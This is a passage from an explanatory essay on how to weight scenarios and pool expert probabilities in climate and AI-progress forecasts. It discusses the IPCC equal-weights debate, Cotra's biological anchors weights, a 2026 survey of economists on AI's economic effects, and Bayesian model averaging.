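Other scientists soon repeated the interval without mentioning the weights. In *Emissions Scenarios* (2005), a post on the blog julesandjames, James Annan objected to an article in *Science* that had quoted 1.7 to 4.9°C as "the 90% probability interval". He argued that it was the 90% interval only for Wigley and Raper and anyone who shared their beliefs about the scenarios, because the IPCC had never endorsed equal weights. Annan also noted that the scenarios omit climate policy, so even perfect weights would only give a forecast for a world that never tried to limit warming.

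The IPCC called its scenarios "equally valid", which is easy to misread as "equally likely". The phrase describes how well the teams built the scenarios. An engineer can likewise write equally sound emergency plans for a flood and an earthquake in a town where floods are far more common.

### Whether to assign probabilities at all

Wigley and Raper credited Stephen Schneider, a Stanford climatologist, and others with pointing out that a range can mislead if nobody explains what it means in terms of probability. Readers may take 5.8°C to be as likely as 3°C, or treat the ends of the range as firm limits.

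Schneider (2006), in *Climate Change*, argues that politicians need probabilities as well as consequences, because risk is the product of the two and they must weigh climate change against housing, security and clean water. He asked colleagues who refused to give probabilities why they weren't all working to stop the next 10-kilometre asteroid. An impact would be a catastrophe, but people worry little about it because they know the chance is about one in 100 million per year. If scientists won't estimate the odds of the emissions scenarios, he argued, politicians will guess what the scientists think. He preferred low-confidence estimates to no estimates.

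Schneider did not want equal weights either, and thought it "ridiculous" to consider the egalitarian B1 world as likely as the fossil-fuelled A1FI. When he asked his audiences which was more probable, no more than half a dozen people out of thousands chose B1. A show of hands is weak evidence, particularly when the speaker describes the choice as one between sharing and personal gain. It also only ranks the scenarios, so people who agree that A1FI is more probable may still disagree about whether it is twice or 20 times as probable.

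Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had both worked on the IPCC scenarios, replied to Schneider in *Nature*. Their 2001 reply, *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate*, urged researchers to study all potential outcomes instead of guessing which is most likely. They objected that emissions depend on human choices. A physicist can estimate climate sensitivity from data on a system that follows fixed laws, but future emissions depend on decisions people have yet to make about families, technology and trade.

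In *Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers*, Lempert, Nakicenovic and colleagues (2004) accept probabilities for many physical quantities but find them less convincing for social and economic ones, which change over time and depend on one another. The 21st century may differ from the 20th as much as the 20th did from the 19th, so past frequencies may be a poor guide. They also expect decision-makers to believe whichever probabilities suit their values. They suggest starting with a policy and looking for the futures in which it fails. An analyst can still run thousands of simulations, but would sort them by whether the policy works and then study what the failures have in common.

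Demographers' projections show that subjective probabilities can be given for outcomes that depend on human choice. The objection to doing so is much stronger when the person using the forecast will also make the choice. A minister deciding whether to tax carbon needs to know what happens with the tax and without it, and a probability that she will introduce it doesn't help her. Annan similarly recommends publishing a separate forecast for each scenario, since people can partly control emissions. But an engineer planning a sea wall can't control world emissions and has to choose a height, so she also needs to know how probable each scenario is.

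Schenk and Lensink (2007), in *Communicating uncertainty in the IPCC's greenhouse gas emissions scenarios*, propose labelling scenarios in words as a compromise, for example by calling B1 "extremely optimistic" about growth in poorer countries. Several scenarios have income per person growing by more than 3% a year for a century in some regions, although no country had sustained more than 3% for even half a century. Schenk and Lensink conclude that the scenarios are clearly not equally plausible. Labels would warn readers of this without claiming much precision, but they can't be used in a weighted sum.

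### How likely are the highest emissions?

The debate resumed in 2020 over a newer set of scenarios. The highest-emissions scenario, SSP5-8.5, requires coal to regain a larger share of the world's energy supply. Critics, including the climate researchers Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters, objected to treating it as the likely result if governments took no further climate action. Hausfather and Peters also recommended assigning probabilities to the scenarios. *Using more realistic scenarios and assigning probabilities is not a robust basis* (2020), a reply from researchers who study decisions under deep uncertainty, argues that a single set of best estimates could make decision-makers falsely certain and lead to costly changes later.

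Srikrishnan, Guan and colleagues (2021), in *Highest CO2 Emissions Scenarios Are Extreme Given Observations and Expert Judgements*, tested how extreme the SSP5-8.5 scenario is. They fitted a simple model of population, economic growth and energy technology to more than a century of data and to expert forecasts. They assumed governments keep their current climate policies and nobody removes carbon dioxide from the air. Their 90% interval for total emissions from 2018 to 2100 was about 700 to 1,800 billion tonnes of carbon. SSP5-8.5 has about 2,100 billion tonnes, and the chance of exceeding that in their model was less than 1%.

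The model somewhat understates the scenario's probability because it doesn't allow coal to regain its share. Srikrishnan and colleagues attribute the result mainly to their lower forecasts of economic growth. They also warn that even with lower emissions, natural feedbacks could produce as much extra heating as SSP5-8.5 describes, so the warming isn't necessarily as improbable as the emissions path.

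Equal weights would be hard to defend here. A forecaster who weighted five scenarios equally would give SSP5-8.5 a probability of 20%. If that scenario stands for every future with emissions above 1,800 billion tonnes, 20% is four times the probability of about 5% that Srikrishnan and colleagues estimate for those futures. A weight of zero would also be a mistake, because engineers design flood defences for rare events, and the height of the worst floods depends heavily on the highest emissions.

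### Why the total depends on the division

The usual justification for equal weights is the principle of insufficient reason, which dates back to Bernoulli and Laplace. Under this principle, someone with no reason to think one possibility more likely than another should give them equal probabilities. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2019), in *Not all carbon dioxide emission scenarios are equally likely*, cite Wigley and Raper's calculation as an application of this principle. The principle works well for a die, which has six faces of the same shape, but the future isn't already divided into equivalent possibilities, so the forecaster must decide what to count as one possibility.

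Take the three-scenario example, in which the chance of the milestone is 60% under fast progress, 25% under middle progress and 5% under slow progress. Equal weights give 30%. Now suppose the forecaster splits the fast scenario into three variants, in which a company, a government or an open research project makes the breakthrough. The chance of the milestone is still 60% in each. She has five scenarios, each with a weight of one-fifth:

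(60% + 60% + 60% + 25% + 5%) / 5 = 42%

The estimate has risen by 12 percentage points, although she has learned nothing about AI. Splitting other scenarios moves it in other directions:

| Division | Weight of each scenario | Chance of the milestone |
|---|---|---|
| Fast, middle and slow | 1/3 | 30% |
| Fast split into three | 1/5 | 42% |
| Middle split into three | 1/5 | 28% |
| Slow split into three | 1/5 | 20% |
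| Fast split into eight | 1/10 | 51% |

If she splits the fast scenario into m variants, the total is (60m + 30) / (m + 2) per cent, which approaches 60% as m grows. If she splits the slow scenario instead, the total approaches 5% as the number of variants grows. She can therefore get almost any answer between 5% and 60% by choosing how many variants of each scenario to include.

If the fast scenario has a probability of one-third, its three variants must share that third. At one-ninth each, they together contribute 20 percentage points, as the undivided scenario did, so the total stays at 30%. Giving every scenario on the longer list one-fifth instead raises the probability of fast progress from one-third to three-fifths, and the forecaster can't consistently believe both figures.

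The IPCC's set changed in this way shortly before publication. A1 originally had four groups, two of them based on fossil fuels. At a meeting in Kathmandu in March 2000, the IPCC merged those two to make the scenarios easier to use. The merger would have lowered A1's share from 57% to 50% if each group had equal weight, but left it at 25% if each storyline did. Wigley and Raper weighted individual scenarios, a third way to divide the set.

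Using a continuous scale does not avoid the problem, because the result depends on which scale is given a uniform distribution. Suppose a forecaster knows only that AI time horizons take between 2 and 8 months to double. If she treats every doubling time in that range as equally likely, there is a 50% chance that it is below 5 months. She could just as well use doublings per year, which range from 1.5 to 6. A doubling time below 5 months means more than 2.4 doublings a year, and if every rate is equally likely, the chance of that is 80%. A uniform distribution on a logarithmic scale gives 66%.

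The number of categories can also affect the estimates of people who don't intend to use equal weights. Ho and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which participants had to divide probability among several intervals. The participants started with an equal share for each interval and adjusted too little. To reduce this effect, Ho and colleagues asked climate experts to compare intervals two at a time. Their first study divided the range of possible emissions in 2100 in three different ways and found no significant difference between the resulting forecasts. But with only 38 experts across the three groups, it could have missed a moderate effect.

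Most of those experts did not consider all levels of emissions equally likely. Ho and colleagues conclude that users should stop treating the scenarios as equally probable. The evidence for this is slightly indirect, because giving scenarios equal weight doesn't necessarily make all levels of emissions equally likely. Wigley and Raper's 35 scenarios, for example, were spread unevenly across the range of heating they would cause.

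A more general rule is to spread the weights as evenly as the forecaster's information allows, with evenness measured by entropy. *Climate scenarios probabilities maximum entropy and indirect elicitation* (Rebonato, Melin and Zhang, 2026) uses this rule in one of its two methods for assigning probabilities to climate scenarios. If the forecaster knows only that the weights add up to one, the rule gives equal weights. Further information, such as a credible average for future emissions, can make the weights unequal. But the standard rule still starts from a list of scenarios, so when the forecaster knows little, splitting a scenario still changes the probabilities.

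### What the number of scenarios measures

The number of scenarios of a given kind depends partly on what their authors wanted to study, so it can mislead a forecaster who takes agreement among independent researchers as evidence that a future is likely. The IPCC gave A1 several groups to show that when rapid growth replaces machinery quickly, small early differences in technology can lead to very different emissions by 2100. It also included scenarios in which poorer countries close much of the income gap with richer ones, because a review had found too few of these among its previous scenarios. Neither reason for adding scenarios makes the futures they describe more likely. AI scenarios have the same bias. The Centre for Future Generations, for example, left out some futures because they mattered less to policymakers.

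Scenarios also often share assumptions. In the IPCC set, 26 of the 40 used the same population and economic growth figures as others from their storyline. The IPCC warned that these were "not independent of each other" and that the other 14 were related too. In the wider literature, many later studies used one of the IPCC's 1992 scenarios, IS92a, as their reference, so anyone counting published scenarios would have counted its assumptions many times.

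A forecaster who averages published AI forecasts can make the same mistake. Ten forecasts based on METR's time-horizon data, for example, would share any error in those data. For n forecasts of similar quality whose errors have a correlation of ρ, the average is only as reliable as this many independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With ten forecasts and a correlation of 0.5, the answer is 1.8.

The natural remedy is to group similar scenarios, give each group a weight and divide that weight among its members. In the AI example, the three fast variants would share a weight of one-third, and the estimate would return to 30%. But the forecaster still has to decide which scenarios are similar, and that depends on the question. The main A1B and B2 scenarios both reach annual emissions of about 13.6 billion tonnes of carbon in 2100, so they are near-duplicates for a question about emissions in that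 year. But they take different paths to that level, and their total emissions over the century, which matter more for warming, are different.

### When equal weights work well

Equal weights are much easier to defend when a forecaster is combining several people's forecasts of the same quantity. Economists have often found it hard to improve on a simple average, even by weighting each forecast by the forecaster's past accuracy.

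Suppose two people forecast the dates of AI milestones. Neither tends to be early or late, and their errors are independent. The first has a mean squared error of 100, which corresponds to a typical error of 10 months, and the second has one of 150. If the first gets weight w, the mean squared error of the combined forecast is

100w² + 150(1 − w)²

The best weights are 60% and 40%, which give an error of 60. Equal weights give an error of 62.5, so knowing the best weights would help very little. The forecaster also has to estimate the best weights from past results, which are partly luck. With ten past forecasts from each person, the estimated weights would often be far from 60% and 40%, and the error would average about 65. Estimated weights would do better than equal ones only after more than about 20 past forecasts.

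The case for a simple average is stronger when the two forecasters tend to make the same mistakes. If their errors have a correlation of 0.9, the formula for the best weights gives 135% to the first forecaster and −35% to the second. Small changes in the record would change these weights a lot, and few people would trust them.

Equal weights do badly if one forecaster is much worse than the other. If the second had a mean squared error of 900, equal weights would give an error of 250, compared with 90 for the best weights and about 95 for weights estimated from ten past results. The case for equal weights therefore holds when the forecasters are about equally good and their records are short.

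Scenarios usually don't meet these conditions. When two forecasters estimate the same date, averaging cancels some of the error if one is too early and the other too late. But at most one of the fast and slow scenarios will happen. Their weights are their probabilities, and there is no reason to expect those to be roughly equal. Many scenario sets include an extreme case to test a policy, and it may be only a tenth as likely as another scenario in the set.

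Scenarios also have no record of past results from which to estimate weights, so the alternative to equal weights is usually judgement, which can be worse. Suppose careful analysis would put the fast, middle and slow scenarios at 10%, 50% and 40%, giving a 20.5% chance of the milestone. Equal weights give 30%, which is closer than the 40.5% an enthusiast would get by choosing 50%, 40% and 10%. This is a reason to distrust the enthusiast's weights, but a forecaster with some knowledge of the subject should be able to do better than both.

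Competing models resemble both forecasts and scenarios. The three growth curves for time horizons all predict the same quantity, as forecasters do, but they describe incompatible worlds. They gave chances of about 70%, 20% and 1% that AI would reach Lifland's threshold within four years. Equal weights would give a combined estimate of 30%, while Lifland's own weights give 41%. Adding a second superexponential curve with the same 70% forecast would raise the equally weighted estimate to 40%. A forecaster who still prefers equal weights should group near-identical models before weighting them, and also publish the result for at least one other reasonable grouping.

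## How can expert judgement set unequal weights?

Ajeya Cotra set unequal weights by judgement in her 2020 biological anchors report. She wanted to estimate when a developer could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Nobody knew how much computation the training would take, so she considered six hypotheses about the amount, gave each a distribution and a weight, and combined the distributions in a weighted mixture.

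Epoch AI, a research institute, describes the six hypotheses in its guide to the report. The evolution hypothesis assumes that training takes as much computation as all nervous systems have done since the first neurons evolved. The lifetime hypothesis assumes it takes as much as one human brain does before the age of 32. Three neural network hypotheses start from the brain's processing power and the way AI training has scaled so far. They differ in the horizon, Cotra's term for how much data it takes to tell whether a small change to the system has helped (unrelated to METR's time horizons). The genome hypothesis assumes that the AI system has about as many adjustable numbers as human DNA has bytes.

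| Hypothesis | Median number of operations | Cotra's weight | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10³² | 20% | 25% |
| Genome | 10³³ | 10% | 35% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 10³⁴ | 30% | 65% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10³⁷ | 15% | 80% |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% | 90% |
| None of these | more than the others suggest | 10% | 100% |

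The running total passes 50% at the medium-horizon hypothesis, but it is only a rough guide because each hypothesis has a wide distribution around its median. Cotra then estimated when developers could afford each amount of computation, given trends in hardware prices, algorithms and spending, and got a median date of about 2050.

Cotra reserved the last 10% only for the possibility that all six hypotheses seriously underestimate the computation needed, so it adds almost nothing to the probability of an early date. Without it, the other weights would each grow by a ninth to total 100%, and a 50% probability by a given date would become 56%.

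If each of the six hypotheses had a weight of 15%, the running total would still pass 50% at the medium horizon. Cotra's judgement mattered more for early dates, because equal weights would have tripled the weight of the lifetime hypothesis, the only one that needed little more computation than developers could soon afford.

In August 2022 Cotra moved her median for transformative AI to about 2040 and raised her probability by 2036 from about 15% to about 35%. She now thought short-horizon training was more likely to be enough, which shifts weight between the hypotheses. She had also lowered her threshold for transformative AI and seen AI systems improve quickly. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) credits Cotra's report with anticipating the AI boom but finds a date in the 2050s no longer plausible.

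### A survey of economists and AI experts

One forecaster's weights depend on what she knows and believes. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), Karger, Kuusela and colleagues collected weights from 69 economists, 52 AI experts from industry and policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public. Superforecasters are people who have forecast other questions with exceptional accuracy, mostly in a tournament run by the American intelligence agencies. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took respondents about eight hours on average.

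Only about 3% of the 4,866 experts the team contacted finished the survey. The economists who did were younger and more often European than those invited, so the team weighted their answers by experience and continent. The largest weight was 13 times the smallest. The weights correct for who replied and don't reflect whose forecasts are more credible.

Respondents read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid progress in AI capabilities by the end of 2030. The descriptions cover research, problem-solving, creativity, robotics and the ability to carry out long tasks. The examples below are from freelance software work.

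| Progress by 2030 | What AI can do in software | Economists | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | About half the jobs that take an experienced person 8 hours | 38.6% | 45.0% | 40.8% |
| Moderate | Almost all jobs of up to 5 days | 47.4% | 42.4% | 41.0% |
| Rapid | All jobs, at least as well as any human freelancer | 14.0% | 12.6% | 18.1% |

The AI experts gave moderate and rapid progress a combined probability of 62%, almost the same as the economists' 61%. Individuals differed much more than the groups did. A quarter of the economists put the probability of slow progress below 17%, and another quarter put it at 60% or more.

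The Forecasting Research Institute also gave a shorter version of the survey to a separate panel in February 2026. The median economist on that panel gave rapid progress a 20% chance, compared with 10% in the main survey. The difference could reflect a change of opinion over the winter or a different set of economists.

### Why the answers add up to one

The three descriptions are long narratives, and most possible futures match none of them exactly. Karger and colleagues therefore asked respondents to imagine a panel of experts meeting at the end of 2030 to choose the scenario that best matched the world, and to give the probability that each scenario would win the most votes. Barring a tie, every possible future counts toward exactly one scenario, so the three probabilities must add up to one.

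The drawback is that each set includes many more futures than its story describes. In the rapid story, a single AI agent writes a novel worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, turns it into a film and negotiates the contracts, while robots fix the plumbing in any home in the world. The probability that all of this happens by 2030 must be lower than the 14% that economists gave to rapid progress being the closest match. Futures with even faster progress also count as rapid, and a complete standstill counts as slow, so a respondent who thinks a standstill is likely cannot report that.

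Uneven progress is harder to classify. If AI outperformed every programmer but robots still struggled with dishes, the panel would have to decide which mattered more. Karger and colleagues told respondents to allow for disagreement on the panel as well as uncertainty about AI. The 14% therefore partly reflects respondents' guesses about how experts will vote.

The conditional forecasts may not match these larger sets. Survey respondents forecast economic growth "assuming" the rapid scenario. Those who picture the whole scenario, including the Pulitzer novel, may give a figure that is too high for the larger set that the 14% applies to.

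These qualifications are easily lost in a summary. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, an article that presents the paper to general readers, uses the "most closely match" wording in its detailed findings. But its opening summary gives a 14% chance of the rapid scenario "materializing", which readers will take to mean the story comes true.

### Vote shares reported as probabilities

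More seriously, an earlier survey reported predictions of experts' choices as probabilities of the scenarios. In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys experts every month. It asked them what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario as the best match at the end of 2030. The average answer for rapid progress was 23%, and the institute reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

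The Effective Altruism Forum post *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* objected that a share of votes is not a probability. Someone who expects 30% of the panel to choose slow progress will answer 30%, whether they are 51% or 99% sure of that share. Similarly, a forecast that a candidate will get 55% of the vote doesn't mean she has a 55% chance of winning. Titotal, the physicist who had criticised the AI 2027 model, described the problem at greater length in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*.

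An invented example shows how far apart the two numbers can be. Suppose an expert gives a 35% chance to a world that most panellists would call slow, 60% to one they would call moderate and 5% to one they would call rapid. She expects nobody to vote for rapid in the slow world, 25% to do so in the moderate world and 80% in the rapid world. Her expected vote share for rapid is

0.35 × 0% + 0.60 × 25% + 0.05 × 80% = 19%

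but her probability that rapid wins is only 5%. The expected shares would equal the probabilities if the panel were certain to be unanimous. Since vote shares also add up to 100%, checking the total doesn't reveal which of the two a respondent has given.

The institute accepted the criticism and rewrote its report to describe the answers as predicted vote shares. The 2026 survey fixed the error by asking for probabilities directly, but it also showed respondents the earlier panel's average vote shares of 29.8%, 47.9% and 22.3%, and some may have used them as a starting point. The economists' 47.4% for moderate progress is very close to the 47.9% they had seen, though their 14% for rapid progress is well below the 22.3%.

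Another criticism, from a comment under titotal's post, is that even the slow scenario describes ambitious progress, so offering it as the lowest option may lead respondents to expect more progress than they otherwise would. The 2026 survey uses the same descriptions and doesn't address this criticism. Testing for this effect would require giving some respondents a different set of scenarios.

### Do the growth forecasts fit the weights?

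Karger and colleagues asked for growth forecasts under each scenario and also for an unconditional forecast, which should take all the scenarios into account. This allows a test of coherence. If the economists' beliefs fit together, the weighted sum of the conditional forecasts should be close to the unconditional one. Their median forecasts for annual growth in the American economy from 2025 to 2030 were 2.0% with slow progress, 2.6% with moderate progress and 3.3% with rapid progress:

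0.386 × 2.0 + 0.474 × 2.6 + 0.140 × 3.3 = 2.47%

The unconditional median was 2.5%. The forecasts for the share of adults in the labour force in 2030 fit nearly as well, with a weighted sum of 60.8% and an unconditional median of 61.0%.

This is weaker evidence of coherence than it looks, because the three growth forecasts are so close together that almost any sensible weights would give a similar result. Equal weights would give growth of 2.63%, and putting all the weight on moderate progress would give 2.6%. In addition, the rule applies to means, but these figures are medians across a group, and errors by different economists can cancel out.

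The researchers had also asked respondents to reconsider when their unconditional forecast fell outside the range of their own conditional forecasts, and dropped the answers of those who did not. This left 64 of the 69 economists in the main growth results, but only 261 of the 401 members of the public. The screening made little difference to the economists' medians, but it removed some of the most clearly inconsistent answers.

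The spread of the forecasts is a stricter test. Suppose someone gives rapid progress a probability of 40% and thinks growth would then have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. The rapid scenario alone contributes 0.4 × 2² = 1.6 to the variance of their overall forecast. If their unconditional forecast has a standard deviation of only 1 point, its variance is 1, which is impossible because the other scenarios can't contribute negative variance. Karger and colleagues found such contradictions in up to about a fifth of the economists' answers, depending on the question. Some may come from the smooth curves the team fitted to each person's percentiles rather than from the person's beliefs.

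### Disagreement about AI and about its effects

Two economists may forecast different growth rates because they expect different progress in AI, or because they expect the same AI to have different effects. Tom Cunningham, an economist, compared published forecasts in 2025 and concluded that people mainly disagree about AI capabilities. But Karger and colleagues found that their respondents mainly disagreed about the effects of the same AI.

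They merged slow and moderate progress into one scenario, fitted a distribution to each economist's forecasts, and divided the total variance for growth up to 2030 into four parts:

| Source of variance | Share |
|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% |
| Disagreement between economists about growth within a scenario | 16.1% |
| Each economist's uncertainty about which scenario will hold | 4.9% |
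| Disagreement between economists about how likely the scenarios are | 0.3% |

Only the 16.1% and the 0.3% measure disagreement, so about 98% of the disagreement is about the effects of AI. The economists' own uncertainty is much larger than either kind of disagreement. For labour force participation in 2050, disagreement about effects accounts for 40% of the total variance and disagreement about the scenarios for 0.2%.

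The 0.3% is easy to misread as agreement about AI. That part of the variance equals

Var(p) × Δ²

where p is an economist's probability for rapid progress and Δ is the difference in average growth between rapid progress and the merged scenario. The published figures imply that Δ is about 1 percentage point and that p has a standard deviation of about 8 points. If the economists thought rapid progress would add 5 points to growth, the same disagreement about its probability would contribute 25 times as much variance. The result therefore depends on their view that even very capable AI would raise growth only modestly by 2030.

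Merging slow and moderate progress also hides the widest disagreement about capabilities, which is about how likely slow progress is. In the table, this counts as disagreement about effects. But the economists' growth forecasts for slow and moderate progress differ by only 0.6 points, and a rough calculation suggests that the hidden disagreement accounts for about 2 of the 16 percentage points. Correcting for it does not change the main conclusion.

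Karger and colleagues also note that two people may imagine different AI systems for the same scenario, and the calculation would again treat this as disagreement about effects. They think the problem is small because respondents' written explanations tended to depart from the scenarios in the same way, with faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics.

The choice of weights matters much more when the conditional forecasts are far apart than when they are close together. Moving 10 percentage points of weight from slow to rapid progress raises the economists' growth forecast by only 0.13 points, so arguing about those weights would be largely a waste of time.

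### Applying the economists' weights

With the economists' weights, the chance of the milestone in the earlier example of fast, middle and slow progress is

0.140 × 60% + 0.474 × 25% + 0.386 × 5% = 22%

The next table repeats the calculation with other weights. It scales up the medians from the February panel of economists to total 100%, because they add up to 95%. Medians need not total 100% even when each person's answers do.

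| Source of the weights | Slow | Middle | Fast | Chance of the milestone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 33% | 33% | 33% | 30% |
| Economists | 39% | 47% | 14% | 22% |
| Superforecasters | 45% | 42% | 13% | 20% |
| Public | 41% | 41% | 18% | 23% |
| Economists on the February panel | 26% | 53% | 21% | 27% |

The milestone and its three conditional chances are invented, so none of these totals is a forecast of a real event. The example's scenarios also have similar names to the survey's but differ in most other ways. To use the economists' weights properly, a forecaster would have to estimate the milestone's chance under each of the survey's own scenarios, taking into account every future that a panel would place in that scenario.

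Averaging the weights first is safe here because everyone uses the same conditional chances. Suppose instead one expert gives fast progress a 40% chance and the milestone a 90% chance if it happens, while another gives 10% and 30%. Fast progress then contributes 36 percentage points to the first expert's total and 3 to the second's, an average of 19.5. Multiplying the average weight of 25% by the average conditional chance of 60% gives only 15 points. When the conditional chances differ, the forecaster should calculate each expert's total before averaging. Karger and colleagues avoid the same error in their pooled distributions by giving economists who think rapid progress more likely more influence on the rapid forecast.

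### Pooling very different probabilities

Suppose one expert gives an AI disaster a probability of 0.1% and another gives it 25%. Linear pooling takes a weighted average of the probabilities, and logarithmic pooling a weighted geometric mean of the odds:

Linear: P = Σ wᵢ pᵢ

Logarithmic: P / (1 − P) = Π [pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ)]^wᵢ

Here pᵢ is each expert's probability, wᵢ is that expert's weight, the weights add up to one, and Π means the terms are multiplied. With equal weights, the average is 12.6%. For the logarithmic rule, the odds are about 0.001 and 0.333, and the square root of their product gives odds of 0.018, or a probability of 1.8%. The average is seven times that probability.

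Linear pooling is correct if exactly one expert's probability is the right one to use and each expert's weight is the chance that theirs is the right one. It then applies the law of total probability again, and gives the same result as drawing one expert at random for each simulation, as the cybersecurity models described earlier do. Almost all of the 12.6% comes from the 50% chance that the second expert's 25% is the right probability. Someone who accepts these assumptions but uses 1.8% to decide how much to spend on prevention will spend too little.

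The linear rule also gives a scenario the same probability however the other scenarios are divided. Suppose one expert gives slow, moderate and rapid progress 85%, 5% and 10%, and another gives them 5%, 85% and 10%. The average for rapid progress is 10%, whether or not slow and moderate are merged. Logarithmic pooling takes the geometric mean for each category and scales the results to total 100%, which raises rapid progress to about 20%. It would give 10% if the forecaster merged slow and moderate first, so its result depends on how the scenarios are divided, as the result did with equal weights.

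Logarithmic pooling handles new evidence better than linear pooling. Suppose both experts learn something ten times as likely if the disaster is coming as if it isn't. Bayes' rule multiplies each expert's odds by ten, which raises their probabilities to about 1% and 77%, an average of 39%. If the forecaster had averaged their original probabilities first and then updated the 12.6%, she would have got 59%. With the logarithmic rule she gets 15% in either order. Linear pooling can also give the same answer in either order, but she has to update the weights as well, because the evidence favours the expert who had thought the disaster more likely.

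The logarithmic rule is also more sensitive to very small probabilities. If the first expert says 0.001% instead of 0.1%, the average barely moves, but the logarithmic result falls from 1.8% to 0.18%. This makes sense if she has good reasons for such a low number, such as detailed knowledge of the safeguards. If she is careless with small numbers, the rule gives her far too much influence. A single answer of 0% brings the pooled probability to zero, whatever anyone else believes.

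The forecaster's choice between the average and the logarithmic rule should depend on why the experts disagree. If they reason from incompatible theories and one of them is badly wrong, the average is easier to defend. If they have seen the same evidence and each has slightly overestimated or underestimated its strength, their errors may cancel in log odds, which favours the logarithmic rule. A difference between 0.1% and 25% looks more like the result of incompatible theories than of small misjudgements. The forecaster could also publish both experts' numbers, or use evidence theory, which lets her leave some belief uncommitted.

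This choice arises only between people. A single forecaster combining her own scenarios must still use the weighted average.

Both rules can be too cautious when experts hold separate pieces of evidence. Suppose two experts start at 50%, and each then finds independent evidence that raises their probability to 80%. Averaging their probabilities or taking the geometric mean of their odds gives 80%, but someone with both pieces of evidence would multiply the odds, 4 × 4 = 16, and reach 94%. Karger and colleagues cite a result by Ranjan and Gneiting (2010) that averaging well-calibrated forecasts produces a badly calibrated one. Some forecasters correct for this by moving the pooled probability further from 50%, but the right amount depends on how much evidence the experts share, which is rarely known for AI.

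The same choice affects intervals. To show the economists' disagreement, Karger and colleagues averaged their distributions, which gave an 80% interval of 0.7% to 4.6% for growth up to 2030. For their main results, they used the median of the economists' 10th percentiles and the median of their 90th percentiles, which gave 1.0% to 4.0%. They prefer the second method for accuracy because it reduces the noise in individual answers. But it also removes most of the disagreement from the interval, so a reader who sees only the narrower range may think the economists agree more than they do.

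### Giving better forecasters more weight

If one expert is more credible than another, the forecaster can use unequal weights with either rule:

| Weight on the expert who says 0.1% | Linear | Logarithmic |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.6% | 0.2% |
| 50% | 12.6% | 1.8% |
| 10% | 22.5% | 15.7% |

When experts disagree this much, their credibility matters a great deal, and the most obvious evidence of it is their record of past forecasts. Suppose the two experts had given the same probabilities, 0.1% and 25%, to each of ten earlier and independent risks, and none of the ten had happened. That outcome had a 99% chance if the first expert was right and about 6% if the second was. Starting from equal weights, Bayes' rule raises the first expert's weight to 95%, and the linear result falls from 12.6% to 1.4%. If one of the ten had happened, the second expert would get a weight of 95% instead, and the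 result would be 24%.

Superforecasters provide some evidence that forecasting skill lasts. Most earned the title by finishing in the top 2% of the American tournament in a given year, and later research found that they stayed accurate in other years. This is a good reason to give them extra weight on questions like the tournament's, which were mainly about geopolitics. Their skill is much less certain to carry over to questions about AI in 2030, because the tournament questions had much shorter deadlines and forecasters received regular feedback.

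In the 2026 survey, the extra weight would hardly matter. Using only the superforecasters' weights changes the total in the milestone example from 22% to 20%. Probabilities vary much more within each group than between groups, so a forecaster would need individual records to choose between the economist who gives slow progress a 17% chance and the one who gives it 60%.

Engineers sometimes test experts before deciding how much weight to give each one. In a method developed by the mathematician Roger Cooke, each expert gives ranges for a set of quantities whose true values the analyst knows or will soon learn. Experts get more weight if their ranges are narrow enough to be informative and contain the true value about as often as their stated confidence implies. Those who do badly may get no weight. The method works only if skill on the test questions predicts skill on the real one, and people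 forecasting AI have few suitable test questions with a horizon of five years or more.

Karger and colleagues asked for some short-term forecasts, including American inflation and unemployment in March 2026, economic growth over 2026, and the year-end revenue of the largest AI company. By mid-2027, each respondent will have a record of five results. The revenue question is the closest to AI progress, but an economist could predict it well and still be wrong about what AI systems will be able to do in 2030. Weights based on so few results, several of them about the ordinary economy, would probably be no more reliable than equal weights.

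## Can data set the weights instead?

New observations of AI progress can also change the weights. If AI systems do something in 2027 that was likely under the fast scenario and unlikely under the slow one, the fast scenario should gain weight. Bayesian model averaging is the standard rule for working out how much. The forecaster multiplies each scenario's old weight by its likelihood, which is the probability of the observation if that scenario holds. She then scales the products to total 100%:

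New wₖ = wₖ × P(data | Sₖ) / Σ wⱼ P(data | Sⱼ)

Suppose she starts from the economists' weights, rounded to 14% for fast progress, 47% for middle and 39% for slow, which give the milestone a 22% chance. Suppose AI systems then pass a difficult test by the end of 2027. The likelihoods in this example are invented.

| Scenario | Old weight | Likelihood of a pass | Product | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
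| Fast | 14% | 0.6 | 0.084 | 32% |
| Middle | 47% | 0.3 | 0.141 | 53% |
| Slow | 39% | 0.1 | 0.039 | 15% |
| All three | 100% | | 0.264 | 100% |

With the new weights, the chance of the milestone is

0.32 × 60% + 0.53 × 25% + 0.15 × 5% = 33%

The weight on fast progress has more than doubled, but middle progress is still the most probable because it started with a much higher weight. Only the ratios between the likelihoods matter, so likelihoods of 6%, 3% and 1% would have given the same weights.

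The products add up to 0.264, so the forecaster's numbers implied a 26% chance of a pass. If AI systems had failed the test, the likelihoods would have been 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9, and her estimate would have fallen to 18%. Before the test, she had a 26% chance of ending up at 33% and a 74% chance of ending up at 18%, which averages to 22%, her starting estimate. If she expects the test to raise her estimate on average, she should raise it now.

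This calculation keeps the chances of the milestone in the three scenarios at 60%, 25% and 5%. Full Bayesian model averaging would update those chances too, since a pass may be a sign that progress is faster than average for that scenario. If the chances rose to 65%, 30% and 8%, the estimate would be 38%.

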